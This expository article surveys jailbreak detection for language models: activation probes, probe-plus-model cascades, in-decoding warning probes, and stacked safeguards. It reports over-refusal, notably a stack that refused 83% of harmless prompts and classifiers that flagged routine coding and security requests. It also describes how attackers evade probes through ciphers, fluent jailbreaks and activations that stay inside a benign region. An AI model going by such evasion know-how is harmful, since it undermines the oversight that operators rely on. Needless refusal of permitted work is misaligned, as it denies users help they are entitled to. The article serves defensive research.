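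All three detectors learned from the same kind of examples, so different training data can't be the reason. The probe differs from the two classifiers in its input. Both classifiers have to work out the meaning of the text from the text itself, so a disguise that confuses one will often confuse the other. The probe reads the activations of the model under attack, which is usually larger than the classifiers and has to understand the request to answer it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses complementary signals, but they don't identify them.

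An experiment with encoded text makes this explanation more plausible. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on harmful requests in five simple ciphers. Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.6, not much better than guessing. After fine-tuning taught the model to read them, the same probe reached 0.99 without retraining. The model's activations contained evidence of the harmful request once it could read the cipher, even though the text still looked strange.

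This doesn't directly apply to fluent jailbreaks, which on Vicuna-7B kept probe scores low and still drew harmful answers. The lower correlation also comes from old attacks that nobody had adapted to the ensemble, and Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the ensemble weights for that comparison. An attacker who targets both detectors at once may find prompts that both miss.

### Google's cascade with two thresholds

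Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for Gemini that uses only the probe for clear cases. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model. Anthropic's system instead gives every exchange above the probe's threshold a second check, however high it scores.

The cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt beat Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the cost savings is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because the probe was right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro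 was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

This cascade again fails when the probe is confidently wrong. On the harmful requests rewritten by another Gemini model, Flash missed 21%, about half as many as the probe. Flash could therefore catch some of the requests the probe missed, but only those where the probe was unsure. The cascade also checks only the user's input, so it can't catch a missed request after the answer begins.

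### Evidence that appears in the answer

Liu and colleagues found that some jailbreaks become detectable in the activations only as the model writes its answer. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers related evidence from diffusion language models, which refine all positions of an answer over several passes instead of writing one token after another. Such a model has activations for the answer before any of its words are final. *Beyond the Prompt* reports that a classifier on the prompt's activations did well on some attacks but missed many examples of another, and that a classifier on the answer's activations caught many of those.

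Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, use no activation probe at all. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer, which suggests that the model can still recognise the harm. Their method tests for this before the answer is finished. At a random fifth of the steps, it temporarily appends "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures how probable a fine-tuned copy of the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical". If d_1 to d_k are the tokens of that continuation, the score is

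$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(d_i)$$

where each probability depends on all the text before the token. This is the logarithm of the phrase's perplexity. A perplexity filter applies the same measure to the attacker's words, which the attacker can choose, while here the defender has fixed the words in advance. A low value means that the warning fits the answer. The system stops the answer if L falls below 2, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

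Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the defence succeeded 95.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% on Mistral-7B, compared with 31.0% and 12.3% for the undefended models. A method that asks the model to assess its own response reached 80.1% and 93.6%. Timing seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly by checking during the answer than by checking once at the end. The defence requires running a second copy of the model alongside the first. All seven attacks were existing methods, so the high success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the check.

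Probes on the answer have a different problem. Technical vocabulary can set them off. The training loss in Constitutional Classifiers++ mostly weights the highest-scoring positions, so a few alarming terms in a harmless discussion of biology can trigger the probe. During training, He and colleagues instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. If one window scores 6 and all others score −1, the maximum is 6, but the average of the top eight is (6 − 7)/8, or about −0.1. In practice, the windows overlap heavily because one ends at every token, so a single 23-token passage can supply all eight. The rule therefore suppresses brief spikes but doesn't require evidence from different parts of the conversation.

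At a false positive rate of 1%, this probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes, a relative gain that would raise a detection rate of 50% to 68%. The gains were smaller on the chemistry tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. He and colleagues didn't test attackers who optimise against the probe. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

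The most striking results for response-time probes no longer count as evidence. In June 2026, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reported that a probe on the first few tokens of an answer stopped nearly all attacks of one type, and it gave separate results for variants selected to score low on the probe. That November, Mitra (2026) added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so the rates for both the probe's successes and its failures are unusable.

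The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. Mitra points out that any defence that intervenes only when the activations at one layer lie outside some benign region can't catch an attack whose activations lie inside it. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show that such attacks exist or are easy to find. But it holds whether the defence checks once or at every token, so moving a monitor from the prompt to the answer helps only if harmful answers leave the benign region.

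### Thresholds that don't transfer

Every additional detector also brings false alarms, often more than its developers planned for. The false positive rate of Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe rose from an intended 1% on everyday instructions to 26% on the harmless prompts in their benchmark. An ordinary probe could produce a jump this large. If scores for both sets of prompts were normally distributed with the same spread, the threshold would lie 2.3 standard deviations above the average for everyday instructions. The benchmark's harmless prompts would only need to average 1.7 standard deviations higher than everyday instructions for 26% of them to exceed it. Harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones share their subjects and vocabulary, so a shift of that size is plausible.

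Google's selected probe shows the same pattern with a single threshold. It flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold with a formula that allows these rates. The last two figures would matter most to a company that sells a coding assistant to security teams.

Developers can measure the problem by testing each threshold on several kinds of harmless text, including text that resembles attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model has no adjustable threshold and refused 26% of the same benchmark prompts, so calibration won't solve the problem for every detector.

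### Eighty-three refusals in a hundred

Alotaibi and Ahmed count any unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whether a detector blocked it or the model declined to answer. The table shows these refusals on Vicuna-7B alongside the success rate of the first attack family.

| Safeguards | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 74% |
| Perplexity filter | 8% | 72% |
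| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 73% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 75% |
| Guard model | 26% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 82% | 57% |
| All seven | 83% | 2.3% |

The perplexity filter stopped no fluent jailbreaks and left the false refusal rate at the model's own 8%. Using the full stack instead of the guard model alone raised that rate from 26% to 83% and lowered attack success by less than a percentage point. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate set, chosen because models tend to refuse them.

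Testing the safeguards individually would not have predicted the 83% refusal rate. The stack answers a prompt only if every safeguard admits it, so the obvious estimate is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refuses, which was 60%. The assembled stack refused all of those prompts and 23 more that no safeguard had refused on its own.

If the members refused prompts independently, their combined refusal rate would be 81%. Alotaibi and Ahmed infer from the lower figure of 60% that the safeguards tend to refuse the same harmless prompts. Part of that overlap comes from the model's own 8% refusal rate, which every member's rate includes. Counting those refusals only once lowers the independent estimate to about 68%, so the detectors overlap less than they appear to when 60% is compared with 81%.

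The 23 extra refusals come from the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, which change how the model responds. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of refusing each of the aggregator's four garbled copies of a harmless prompt, and the priming instructions raise that to 60%. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least three rises from 8% to 48%. The model might well have answered with either safeguard alone, so separate tests would have missed the problem. A perplexity filter and a prompt probe only read the prompt, so they can't interact in this way and should add no refusals beyond those that each causes separately.

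On Llama-2-7b-chat, the full stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets. The model refused half of the benchmark's harmless prompts even without safeguards, which made it hard to measure what the stack added.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

In that stack, any member could block a prompt by itself. In a cascade, the first alarm only triggers a second check, so false alarms do much less harm. In a million exchanges, Anthropic's probe would escalate about 55,000 and the full system would refuse about 500. The second check would clear more than 99% of the escalated exchanges, and those users would get their answers. If the system refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would refuse 110 times as many. Users whose exchanges are escalated may wait slightly longer, and the operator pays for 55,000 additional classifier runs.

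Operators can also send a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In a post on the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic explains that requests flagged by a classifier go to Claude Opus 5, which can't give a malicious user as much help. Someone with a harmless question still gets an answer, though possibly a weaker one, so the operator can set thresholds lower than if every flag meant a refusal.

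Frequent false alarms are still a nuisance. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service, it warned that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adapted its classifiers to new threats. It also apologised for initially hiding one set of safeguards from users.

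Rerouting also makes a model harder to test. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026, because its safeguards refused some of their test prompts and rerouted others to Claude Opus 4.8. The testers couldn't easily tell which model had produced an answer.
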